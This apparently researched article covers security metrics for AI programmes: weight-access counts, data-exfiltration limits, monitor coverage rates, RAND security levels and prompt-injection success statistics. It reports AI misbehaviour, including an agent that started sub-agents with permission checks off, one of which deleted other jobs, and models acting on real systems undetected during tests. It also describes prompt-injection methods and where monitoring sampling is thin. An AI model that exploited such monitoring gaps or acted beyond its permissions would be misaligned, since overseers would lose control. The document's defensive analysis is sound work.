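# Security metrics in AI programmes and how making them visible changes behaviour

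## What is a security metric for an AI programme, and who sees it?

A security metric is a quantity that an organisation measures in the same way over time to judge how well it protects something and to decide what to do next. An AI programme is the people, models, data, code and computers with which an organisation builds or runs AI systems. Its security metrics include the share of accounts that can open a trained model's files, the share of test attacks on a chatbot that succeed, and the average time engineers take to repair a known software flaw. The practice comes from ordinary computer security, where companies and government agencies counted unpatched machines and overdue repairs long before they used language models. Many organisations also show the metrics to the teams being measured, hoping that a team that can see its overdue repairs will do them sooner. Much of the evidence on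 whether this works comes from outside AI.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, get more attention than any other asset, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that the thief could run and adapt the model without doing any further research.

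They focus on the know-how behind a model, such as its architecture, training recipe and tricks for cleaning data. It is in code, documents and researchers' heads, and some of it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The training data and the computers that train and run the models also need protection.

Attackers can do harm without stealing a model, because tampering with training data or training code can change how the model behaves. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals published by Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, defines the company's security work as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed or changed goals, includes a scenario in which very sophisticated attackers alter a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own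 aims.

Deployed models and agents (models that act through other software, such as by running code or sending messages) face a different kind of attack, since anyone who can write to them can try to get them to do something harmful. AI programmes also rely on ordinary company systems, such as email, chat and contractors' logins, that attackers can exploit. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two reported cases. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

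RAND sorts attackers into five levels of capacity, from amateurs to the most capable states, and pairs them with five security levels. A measure of protection therefore means little without a specified attacker, because a defence that stops a criminal gang may do nothing against an intelligence service.

Insiders can be a threat at any level of this scale. Some steal, and others talk too freely at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, who rated attacks through people, and through weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Anthropic also counts AI models as possible insiders, and plans to search its internal records for worrying behaviour by both people and models. Insider risk is hard to measure because a company has no record of its researchers' conversations, whereas it can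 count the servers that hold its weights.

### Measures, metrics and targets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its guidance on security measurement, Special Publication 800-55, in December 2024. *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 1* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) defines a measure as a quantifiable, objective value that results from measurement. It defines a metric as a measure, or the result of some other assessment, that an organisation uses to track progress, make decisions and improve performance against a target. The target is a range, or an upper or lower bound, and often comes with a date.

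Under a narrow definition, a measure is a number that keeps its meaning wherever it appears, such as "98 per cent of authorised accounts belong to current employees". If an organisation rates itself "level 3", the rating is not a measure, because the 3 stands for a set of qualities. RAND's security levels are therefore assessment results. A company can still use them as a metric, but it cannot average them or call level 4 twice as good as level 2.

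Suppose that 400 accounts can read a company's model weights and that 380 of them require a physical security key at login. On 1 March the measure is 380/400, or 95 per cent. If the company takes this measure every month by the same rule and uses it to decide where to send engineers, it is a metric. "100 per cent by 1 July" is a target. Now suppose that the 20 accounts without keys belong to contractors, and someone redefines the count to cover only employees. The metric rises to 380/380, or 100 per cent, but the weights are as exposed as before. For this sort of reason, Schroeder and colleagues recommend writing down the formula, scope, data source and date of every measure. They also recommend that, where possible, someone other than the owner of the information collect it.

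AI developers' published targets are often looser than that. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them. The test of completion was a report, written by Anthropic itself, on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

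### Coverage, activity and outcome

Security metrics differ most in how close they come to what happens when somebody attacks.

A coverage metric is the share of systems or people to which a protective measure applies. NIST calls this an "implementation measure", and its examples include the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. For example, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it now signs all of its internal token traffic, which would put coverage of that traffic at 100%. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and signing them makes it possible to check that the stream has not changed in transit. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The coverage figure does not measure whether a skilled attacker could get round the signing.

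An activity count records how much work the defenders did, such as how many tests they ran, flaws they patched or reports they read. Hundreds of people have taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which indicates how much searching went on, but the model could be just as easy to break with twice as many participants. Measures of speed are similar because they also describe the defenders' work. The best known is the mean time to remediate (MTTR), the average time from finding a flaw to fixing it, counting only flaws already fixed. Schroeder and colleagues prefer MTTR to the number of flaws patched in a year as a measure of how efficiently an organisation patches.

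An outcome metric measures what happened under attack, real or simulated. NIST's "effectiveness" and "impact" measures come closest, for example the share of incidents that badly configured access controls caused over five years, or the cost of dealing with incidents. An AI example is the result of the jailbreak goal. Anthropic built an automated red team, which is software that attacks a system with its owner's permission. It compared this software with the bug bounties it had run between April and September 2026 against its biological-weapons classifiers, the filters that block help with such weapons. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, the software beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

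That result was measured under simulated attack, but it ranks two attackers and does not show how often the filters held. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, is the more direct outcome metric.

Organisations tend to start with coverage metrics because they are the easiest to collect. Schroeder and colleagues advise them to put these in place first, then shift effort towards measuring effectiveness, efficiency and impact while still tracking coverage. Because AI programmes are young, they are likely to have much more coverage data than outcome data.

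### Why security is harder to measure than sales or uptime

Serious breaches are rare, so they provide much less data than a shop's sales records or a website's uptime checks. A monitor that checks a site once a minute produces 525,600 observations a year. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how government and industry could improve security at AI developers, finds little precedent to show how a private company's lapse in this field could cause serious harm to society, in contrast to nuclear energy or electric power. Ordinary software businesses have the same problem. The security team at Twilio, a communications-software company, wrote in *Security Metrics that Count* (2021) that "it's hard to quantify things that don't happen".

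A clean record is weak evidence of good security. If a careless company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious theft each year and a careful one has a 2 per cent chance, their chances of a clean record after one year are 90 and 98 per cent. After ten years at the same odds, they are about 35 and 82 per cent. In this example, even a decade without a serious theft favours the view that a company is careful by only a little over two to one, and no AI company has had a decade of stable conditions.

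Some breaches also go unnoticed, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The mean time to detect, the average time a problem exists before someone finds it, excludes every problem that nobody has found. Incident counts depend on who reports, and Schroeder and colleagues treat a database as suspect if only a few parts of an organisation contribute to it. Better detection can also make security look worse. Whenever Twilio's team connected another scanning tool to its dashboard, the number of flaws shown spiked, and the team had to explain that it was only seeing more of them.

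Security metrics also differ from sales forecasts because attackers look for whatever the defences miss. Anthropic commits to maintaining the rigour of its protections but does not promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting. The company also describes security as a matter of the weakest link, so averages can be misleading. If a control covers 99 per cent of a thousand machines, an attacker may need only one of the ten it doesn't cover.

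Fortune (2026) reported in April that there was no agreement on what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, or on whether guidance should focus on capabilities or outcomes. People often confuse a model that is good at security work with one that is secure. A model may be good at finding flaws in code and still be fooled by a simple trick. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) stresses this distinction and compares AI security today with software security in 1998. It predicts that AI will take the same route as software, towards checking whether organisations follow good engineering processes, and that this will not produce a direct measure of security.

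That forecast is probably right, but process checks are still coverage and activity metrics. NIST takes a more relaxed position, that perfect measurement is impossible and organisations should try out relative measures and track them over time. A consistent trend may be enough for a team that wants to know whether it is improving, but not for a board that wants to know whether a foreign state could steal the weights.

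### Who sees the number

At Twilio, a technology company but not an AI developer, executives asked for numbers for the whole organisation, vice-presidents for their own business units and product managers for their products. Engineering managers wanted to know how many flaws were open and which ones their teams should fix first.

The same number can be used differently by each reader. Suppose a product has 14 severe flaws past their remediation deadline, the time allowed for fixing them. The team that owns the product can use the number to see how many overdue fixes it has to make. When all staff can see it beside other teams' figures, they can compare the teams, and Twilio deliberately turned its figures into a contest over who could fix the most.

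Executives and the board read the same 14 as a question about money and time, because the repairs need funding and may delay a release. That trade-off can be hard in AI, where Mitch and colleagues warn that competing laboratories may see security as a costly constraint that slows them down. The executives' role is therefore to supply staff and budget. *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 2* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), the companion guide on running a measurement programme, makes the chief executive responsible for funding the work and the chief information officer responsible for naming people with the authority and resources to fix the problems it finds.

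Once a security metric is published, customers and policymakers read it as a sign of how seriously a company takes security, and attackers may use it to work out where to look. Anthropic handles this by publishing a redacted roadmap and giving the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to coordinate.

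Regulators are another audience, between company insiders and the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that developers report indicators of insider threat mainly to regulators, in confidence. Security metrics are sensitive even inside a company, because a complete list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker. Schroeder and colleagues advise protecting measurement data as strictly as the system it describes.

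### From a number to a safer system

The NIST guide treats measurement as a loop. Staff collect the data, compare them with the target, look for the cause of any gap, choose a fix, apply it and measure again. Finding the cause matters because different causes need different fixes. If too few systems have an approved security plan, for example, the reason may be missing guidelines, too little expertise or conflicting priorities.

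For a metric to improve security, someone must collect it, someone must show it to a person who acts on it, and the action must make the programme more secure. Any of these steps can fail. The count may leave out the contractors, or the person who sees it may have no budget. That person may act to improve the number rather than security (Goodhart's law). Or the team may fix all 14 flaws while an attacker comes in through the chat system. Twilio reported that its teams took ownership of open flaws and fixed them once they had seen the reports. This is one company's account of how people acted after seeing a metric, with no comparison group, and it includes no figures on whether attackers succeeded less often afterwards.

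## How do AI companies measure the protection of model weights and training systems?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company added more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones, including limits on the flow of data out of secure systems, a second person's approval before an employee can open the weights, a block on unapproved software on staff computers, and stricter review of changes to sensitive code.

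Very few of these controls have a ready-made metric. To know whether a control works, a company has to decide what to count and what to divide the count by.

### Who can open the weights

The most basic indicator is the number of accounts that can read the weight files. Some belong to people and others to the servers that load the weights to answer users' questions. The total is more useful alongside a second number, such as how many of those accounts have used their access recently. If 320 employees at a hypothetical company can read the weights and 60 have done so in the past three months, the company could probably remove access from most of the other 260 without interrupting anyone's work. An attacker would then have fewer logins worth stealing.

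A low count of people who can read the weights can understate access because it covers only listed storage locations, so it misses a copy in a researcher's temporary folder. Anthropic tries to prevent such copies with technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The count also omits administrators who cannot read the weights today but can change the access rules.

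A person may not need a model's weights to gain unauthorised access to it. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so an accurate record of weight access would not have shown the problem.

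In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. ASL-3 is not meant to protect against such people. The access count therefore covers the employees whom the company does not promise to stop. Removing people from the access list moves them into a group that the company's controls do cover, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

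### Approval by a second person

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who wants to access the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over only one employee's account should not be able to reach the weights.

One indicator is the share of weight access that a second person approved, but the result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose that people opened the weights 1,000 times in a month, 940 times with approval through the company's system and 60 times through an emergency route. Dividing by requests made through the system gives 940/940, or 100 per cent. Dividing by every human reading in the storage logs gives 94 per cent. Adding 49,000 automatic readings by servers to the denominator brings the result below 2 per cent.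 This last figure may be normal, because nobody can approve each server restart by hand. Servers need a different control with its own indicator.

People can also start approving requests out of habit. Anthropic asks employees to confirm commands written by Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. This was probably because almost every command was harmless, so people stopped being careful. Weight access requests are rarer and more serious, but a company that reports 100 per cent approval should probably also track how often the second person refuses.

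Exceptions and bypasses to security controls are worth counting separately. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce those to its own controls and to make its metrics on resolving them on time more visible, but it did not say how many exceptions existed. AI developers rarely say publicly that they want to show a security metric more widely in order to get work done.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so they are slow to steal. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and described this as more unusual and experimental than its other controls. In 2025 it called the limits preliminary, but expected that they would eventually be low enough to make it very hard for a thief to copy a model before someone noticed. It has not published the limits.

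In a hypothetical example, a model takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, so copying the whole model takes 100 days. If the security team notices on day 30 and cuts the connection, the thief has 600 gigabytes, less than a third of the model. If the team notices on day 101, the limit has only delayed the theft. The limit therefore prevents the theft of the whole model only if the team detects it within 100 days, and the average detection time doesn't show how often that happens. A team that detects intrusions in 30 days on average, but takes more than 100 days for one in ten, would still lose the model one time in ten.

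AI developers have failed to notice incidents for that long. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, concerns incidents in which Anthropic's models acted on real systems during tests. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company started reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No weights were involved, and a security team may well watch outgoing data more closely than test records. But in the example, a thief who went undetected for 90 days would have 1,800 of the 2,000 gigabytes.

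A thief could also need fewer than 100 days. Engineers often store weights at lower precision, which makes the files smaller but reduces quality somewhat. A thief who first compressed the model to a quarter of its size would need 25 days. If the company had five separate routes out of its network, each with its own limit of 20 gigabytes, a thief using all of them would need 20 days for the uncompressed model and 5 days for the compressed one. The useful figure is the sum of the limits on every route an attacker could use, and a single route without a limit makes the other limits irrelevant. This sum gets harder to track as a company grows. Anthropic's models, for example, run on several cloud providers' computers as well as its own service.

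A limit on outgoing data does much less to protect small secrets. At twenty gigabytes a day, or about 230 kilobytes a second, a one-megabyte document describing a training method would leave in around four seconds. Anthropic reported that setting the limits also helped it detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

### The share of activity that leaves a record

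Detection depends on records, and the internal records that Anthropic plans to search are meant to cover all its critical AI development activities by January 2027. One indicator would be the share of these activities that are in the records. This share is hard to calculate because someone has to list the activities and decide which are critical. If the list is incomplete, the percentage could overstate coverage.

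The closest published figures concern Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than thieves, but the agents work on the same computers that a thief would want to reach. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, for more than 90 per cent of employees, a supervising model checked at least 10 per cent of the code changes and commands that Claude Code produced. The remaining employees included some who had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data.

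The supervising model raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed the common false alarms, a third summarised what remained, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial attacks, and 98 to 100 per cent of the attacks in two smaller sets of 46 and 37. Anthropic called the evaluation an early pilot and did not test the filter that removes false alarms, so an attack would count as caught in these figures even if the filter then discarded it.

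By August 2026 the company had published more detailed rates. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the 186-page report, lists them as follows.

| Internal traffic | Share checked by a monitoring model |
|---|---|
| Reasoning output from common agent tools | All of it, output only |
| Reasoning output that contains tool use | 5%, output only |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25%, with the prompt |
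| Other traffic that contains tool use | 0.2%, with the prompt |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text that agents produced reached the monitor that checks both prompts and outputs, but some traffic was sampled at rates from 25 per cent down to almost nothing. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, if the sampling is independent, the monitor has about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one action in a run of 100. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

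The small share of activity that a logging system misses may matter more than the large share it records. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use was not logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

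A lack of alerts may also mean that monitoring is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for data-labelling contractors also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. This affected some 133 million exchanges. A chart of flags from that traffic would have shown zero for all eleven months.

These all measure how much a system monitors. Attacking the system gives a better idea of what it would detect, and Anthropic did let an outsider try this. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

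### Signed traffic and signed code

Signing a model's outputs guards against tampering with the model but not against theft. Anthropic wanted to attach a signature that would tie outputs to one specific set of weights, so that a secretly modified model could be detected.

Signatures already cover all the company's internal token traffic, but they do not by themselves show which model wrote it. The check that does this is still a prototype, although it runs on the systems that serve real users. The 100 per cent figure is the share of internal traffic that is signed, so it leaves out whatever customers receive.

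Even a complete check of both kinds would miss some attacks. Copying the weights leaves the traffic unchanged, and an attacker who plants bad examples in the training data produces a harmful model whose weights still pass a signature check.

Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on each change to code repositories that hold model weights or security software, and extra reviews on some changes. The share of changes with valid signatures is easy to calculate, but a valid signature shows only that someone used an approved key, which could be stolen. The share of code that people review depends on which code the company counts. Human review covers most of the important code that Anthropic uses directly in building models, but only some of its research code, which staff do not always merge into the main repository.

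### Data centres and staff

Physical security has the fewest published measurements. A company could report the share of its sites that pass an inspection, or the share of computers holding model weights that are at those sites. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own. It had also built a small prototype of an isolated research environment, but focused mostly on measuring how much it reduced productivity and left physical controls for later.

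A high pass rate would mean little without the details of the inspection. Guards, cameras and locked cages stop burglars, but they may not protect against a bribed technician or a component altered before delivery. When other companies run the buildings, the developer also has to rely on their staff. Anthropic requires partners to apply equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval before access to deployed models.

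Security staffing is relatively easy to count, but it measures effort rather than results. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and the company reported 5.2 per cent in May 2025, including "security-adjacent" roles. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be two employees above the minimum, so reaching it could depend on how the company classified a couple of jobs.

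### RAND's five levels

None of these indicators shows whether a particular attacker could steal the model, which is what a government or a board is likely to ask. RAND's security levels are an attempt to answer that question.

| Level | What a system at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attackers |
| SL2 | Professional attackers taking opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
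| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

SL5 assumes a more skilled attacker than SL4 does, and one that wants the model more. A leading intelligence service runs many operations at once, and a company might withstand a routine operation but not one that the service had made a top priority.

RAND describes example systems with the protective measures it would expect at each level, so that organisations can place themselves. An assessor compares the organisation with the example and judges whether the attacker would probably fail. The definitions are worded cautiously because this judgement does not come from observing attacks. A system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely" withstand its attackers, while for SL5 the claim need only be plausible. Nobody has run a controlled test with a real top-priority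 operation by a major state. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind the levels, proposes quarterly exercises in which US military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of advanced state operations.

Attackers also improve, some with the help of AI tools. A company that changes nothing can therefore fall to a lower level, whereas its count of accounts would stay the same.

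A single level for a whole company is also misleading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and for the know-how behind a model, and they consider it reasonable for an organisation to aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other. They describe their framework as a way to work out what an organisation would probably need to protect a particular asset from a particular attacker, and they leave the organisation to decide whether it should. Used like this, the levels are a planning tool, and "we are at SL3" is an estimate that needs a named asset, a date and an assessor.

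### Where the leading developers stand

The most direct recent estimate is in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which in 2026 put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is the author's judgement, and the essay includes no audit or scoring of individual companies, although its notes compare some controls with RAND's lists. For example, Anthropic's block on unapproved software matches an SL4 measure. The essay counts the company's limits on outgoing data as progress towards SL4, because they work at the network level and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

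Anthropic's own description is broadly compatible with that estimate for outside attackers. The company designed ASL-3 to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. State programmes that specifically target the company are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with similar resources. However, RAND includes insider threats in SL3, while Anthropic excludes any insider who can get access to systems that process weights, so by its own description the company falls short of at least part of SL3.

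Nevo's 2025 assessment was less favourable, but it was based on the commitments in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's published frameworks. Google DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass deaths. OpenAI made no commitment to specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. A company may do more than it has promised, so an estimate of SL3 for current practice is consistent with a plan for SL2. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a determined attack by a highly capable state.

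In August 2026 Anthropic stated that no frontier AI developer, including itself, could yet stop the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The company does not commit to reaching that level if its competitors do not.

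The evidence suggests that the leading companies are roughly near SL3 against outsiders and less well protected against their own staff, with no good case that they meet SL4. It does not support ranking them, because the estimates rest on public descriptions and a few known incidents, and a company that publishes more gives an assessor more faults to find.

### Who publishes figures

Anthropic publishes figures on staffing, the monitoring of its agents and tests of that monitoring. For its model weights, it describes ten named controls but gives no counts of accounts, exceptions or covered machines. The August 2026 report contained caveats about six of the ten controls, but the public version redacts the caveats and does not identify the six. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a control applies to nearly all of the relevant systems or to half of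 them.

OpenAI's published framework mostly covers when extra protection should apply. Models that reach its "Critical" threshold, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, need additional safeguards during development even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found that the measures, timelines and process were vague or missing, and that there was less public detail about OpenAI's controls than about Anthropic's. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind's commitment includes a target level, which is more specific than a general promise but does not measure the company's current protection.

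Third parties have audited the design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, and the company holds several standard security certifications. Design auditors assess whether a control would work if the company applied it as described, but not how often staff bypass it. Mitch and colleagues expect self-regulation to leave security uneven across the industry. The strictest of their proposals would have the US government inspect high-risk developers in person, run its own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and require quarterly risk reports. Inspectors with that access could compare a company's percentages with its storage logs and see the list of exceptions.

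## How do they measure attacks on deployed models and the backlog of software flaws?

Outcome metrics are better for deployed models than for model weights. A developer can attack its own chatbot thousands of times a day and count how often the attacks work, but it cannot stage a foreign state's theft of its weights every week. There is also plenty of data on software flaws. In 2026 AI tools found flaws so quickly that the number awaiting repair became a metric in its own right.

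### Attack success rate

If testers make 1,000 attempts on a model and 10 succeed, the attack success rate is 1 per cent. The figure depends on which attacks the testers use, how many tries they allow and who decides whether an attempt worked.

The choice of attacks can greatly change the result. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, has a tool called Shade that learns to write better attacks by trying them on a model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a document about a model's tests, published at release) reports results from two versions of Shade. On 40 coding scenarios, the older version succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts against another model, Claude Opus 5. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts against the same model on the same scenarios. Opus 5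 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older version but worse against the newer one.

A fixed list of known attacks is an even weaker test, because a model can resist every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to a new one.

It is easy to tell whether an attack worked when the attacker wants the model to take an action. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Attacks meant to make a model write harmful text are harder to judge. In one election test, a model kept refusing to make a list of campaign supporters with fabricated identities, but while refusing it described how someone could construct one. Only a strict judge would count that as a successful attack.

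When the user is the attacker, developers usually report how often the model refuses. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each on Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The model refused 90.3 per cent of them and helped with 98.4 per cent of a matching set of requests that sounded risky but were allowed. Opus 5 refused 83.6 per cent of the harmful requests and helped with 99.7 per cent of the allowed ones. Publishing both numbers is sensible because a model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything.

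A count of blocked requests is harder to interpret, because a drop could mean fewer false alarms or weaker filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

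### One try or a hundred

A model can be easy to break even if each try has a low success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1 per cent per try, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within ten tries, about 63 per cent within 100, and more than 99 per cent within 500.

Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model after three different numbers of attempts, so readers can check the formula against them.

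| Tries | Chance of a success if tries were independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Over ten tries the formula is nearly right, but over 100 it greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success. The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If one of a test's 100 scenarios always broke and the other 99 never did, the success rate per try would be 1 per cent, but someone who attacked a randomly chosen scenario 100 times would still have only a 1 per cent chance of breaking it.

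VentureBeat reported on February 2026 tests of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would be almost certain to succeed, but the measured success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. These percentages equal 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's current test of this kind has 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, attacks without safeguards failed in three scenarios even after 200 attempts, and each scenario accounted for about seven percentage points.

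Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who studies each failure before trying again will do better than the formula predicts, although a long series of attempts is easier for a defender to notice.

For these reasons, a system card may give, for the same test, both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Against Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the older version of Shade succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts. With 200 independent attempts per scenario at that rate, it would have succeeded at least once in about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in 7.

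### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's example is an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to.

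The September system card has the most detailed recent figures. The results below are for Fable 5.1, which reasons in writing before it acts. The safeguards in the last column are mainly probes, which check incoming material for what look like planted instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Tries allowed | Without these safeguards | With them |
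|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: 37 scenarios, 1,804 fixed attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
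| Browser, attacks from professional testers | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Every row gives a success rate for prompt injection against the same model, and the rates range from 0 to nearly 57 per cent. In the newer Shade results, the measured benefit of the probes also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. The probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but reduced the number of broken scenarios only from 38 to 36. They would therefore help a great deal against an attacker with one chance, but hardly at all against one with 200.

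Much of this measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1, because a filter passes requests that look like hacking to the older model. In the newer Shade test, about 64 per cent of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate is the relevant one for customers, who get the same mixture, but a researcher who wanted to know whether the new model was harder to fool would need the separate figures. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

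The zero in the browser test comes from 1,100 attempts. If those were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent would still be compatible with it. Anthropic's testers also reused attacks they had written against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test did not include an attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1. In July, Anthropic had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was about as strong a claim as such a result can support. In September, on a different set of 110 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven without safeguards and in none with them.

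Anthropic argues that Shade is stronger than a real attacker, who would not know the exact task and would risk detection with every attempt. That is fair for an attack on one company but less reassuring for mass attacks, because an attacker who sends one email to 1,000 inboxes gets 1,000 tries while contacting each recipient only once. At 0.1 per cent per try, one would succeed on average. Because every agent would read the same text, successes would probably cluster, with most emails failing everywhere and a few working on many agents.

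### Which rates can be compared

Models are safest to compare when they take the same test on the same date with the same safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark in September, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8 per cent against Opus 5 and 6.5 per cent against Fable 5. Gray Swan tested all three with the same filters, so it's reasonable to conclude that Fable 5.1 resisted this set of attacks best.

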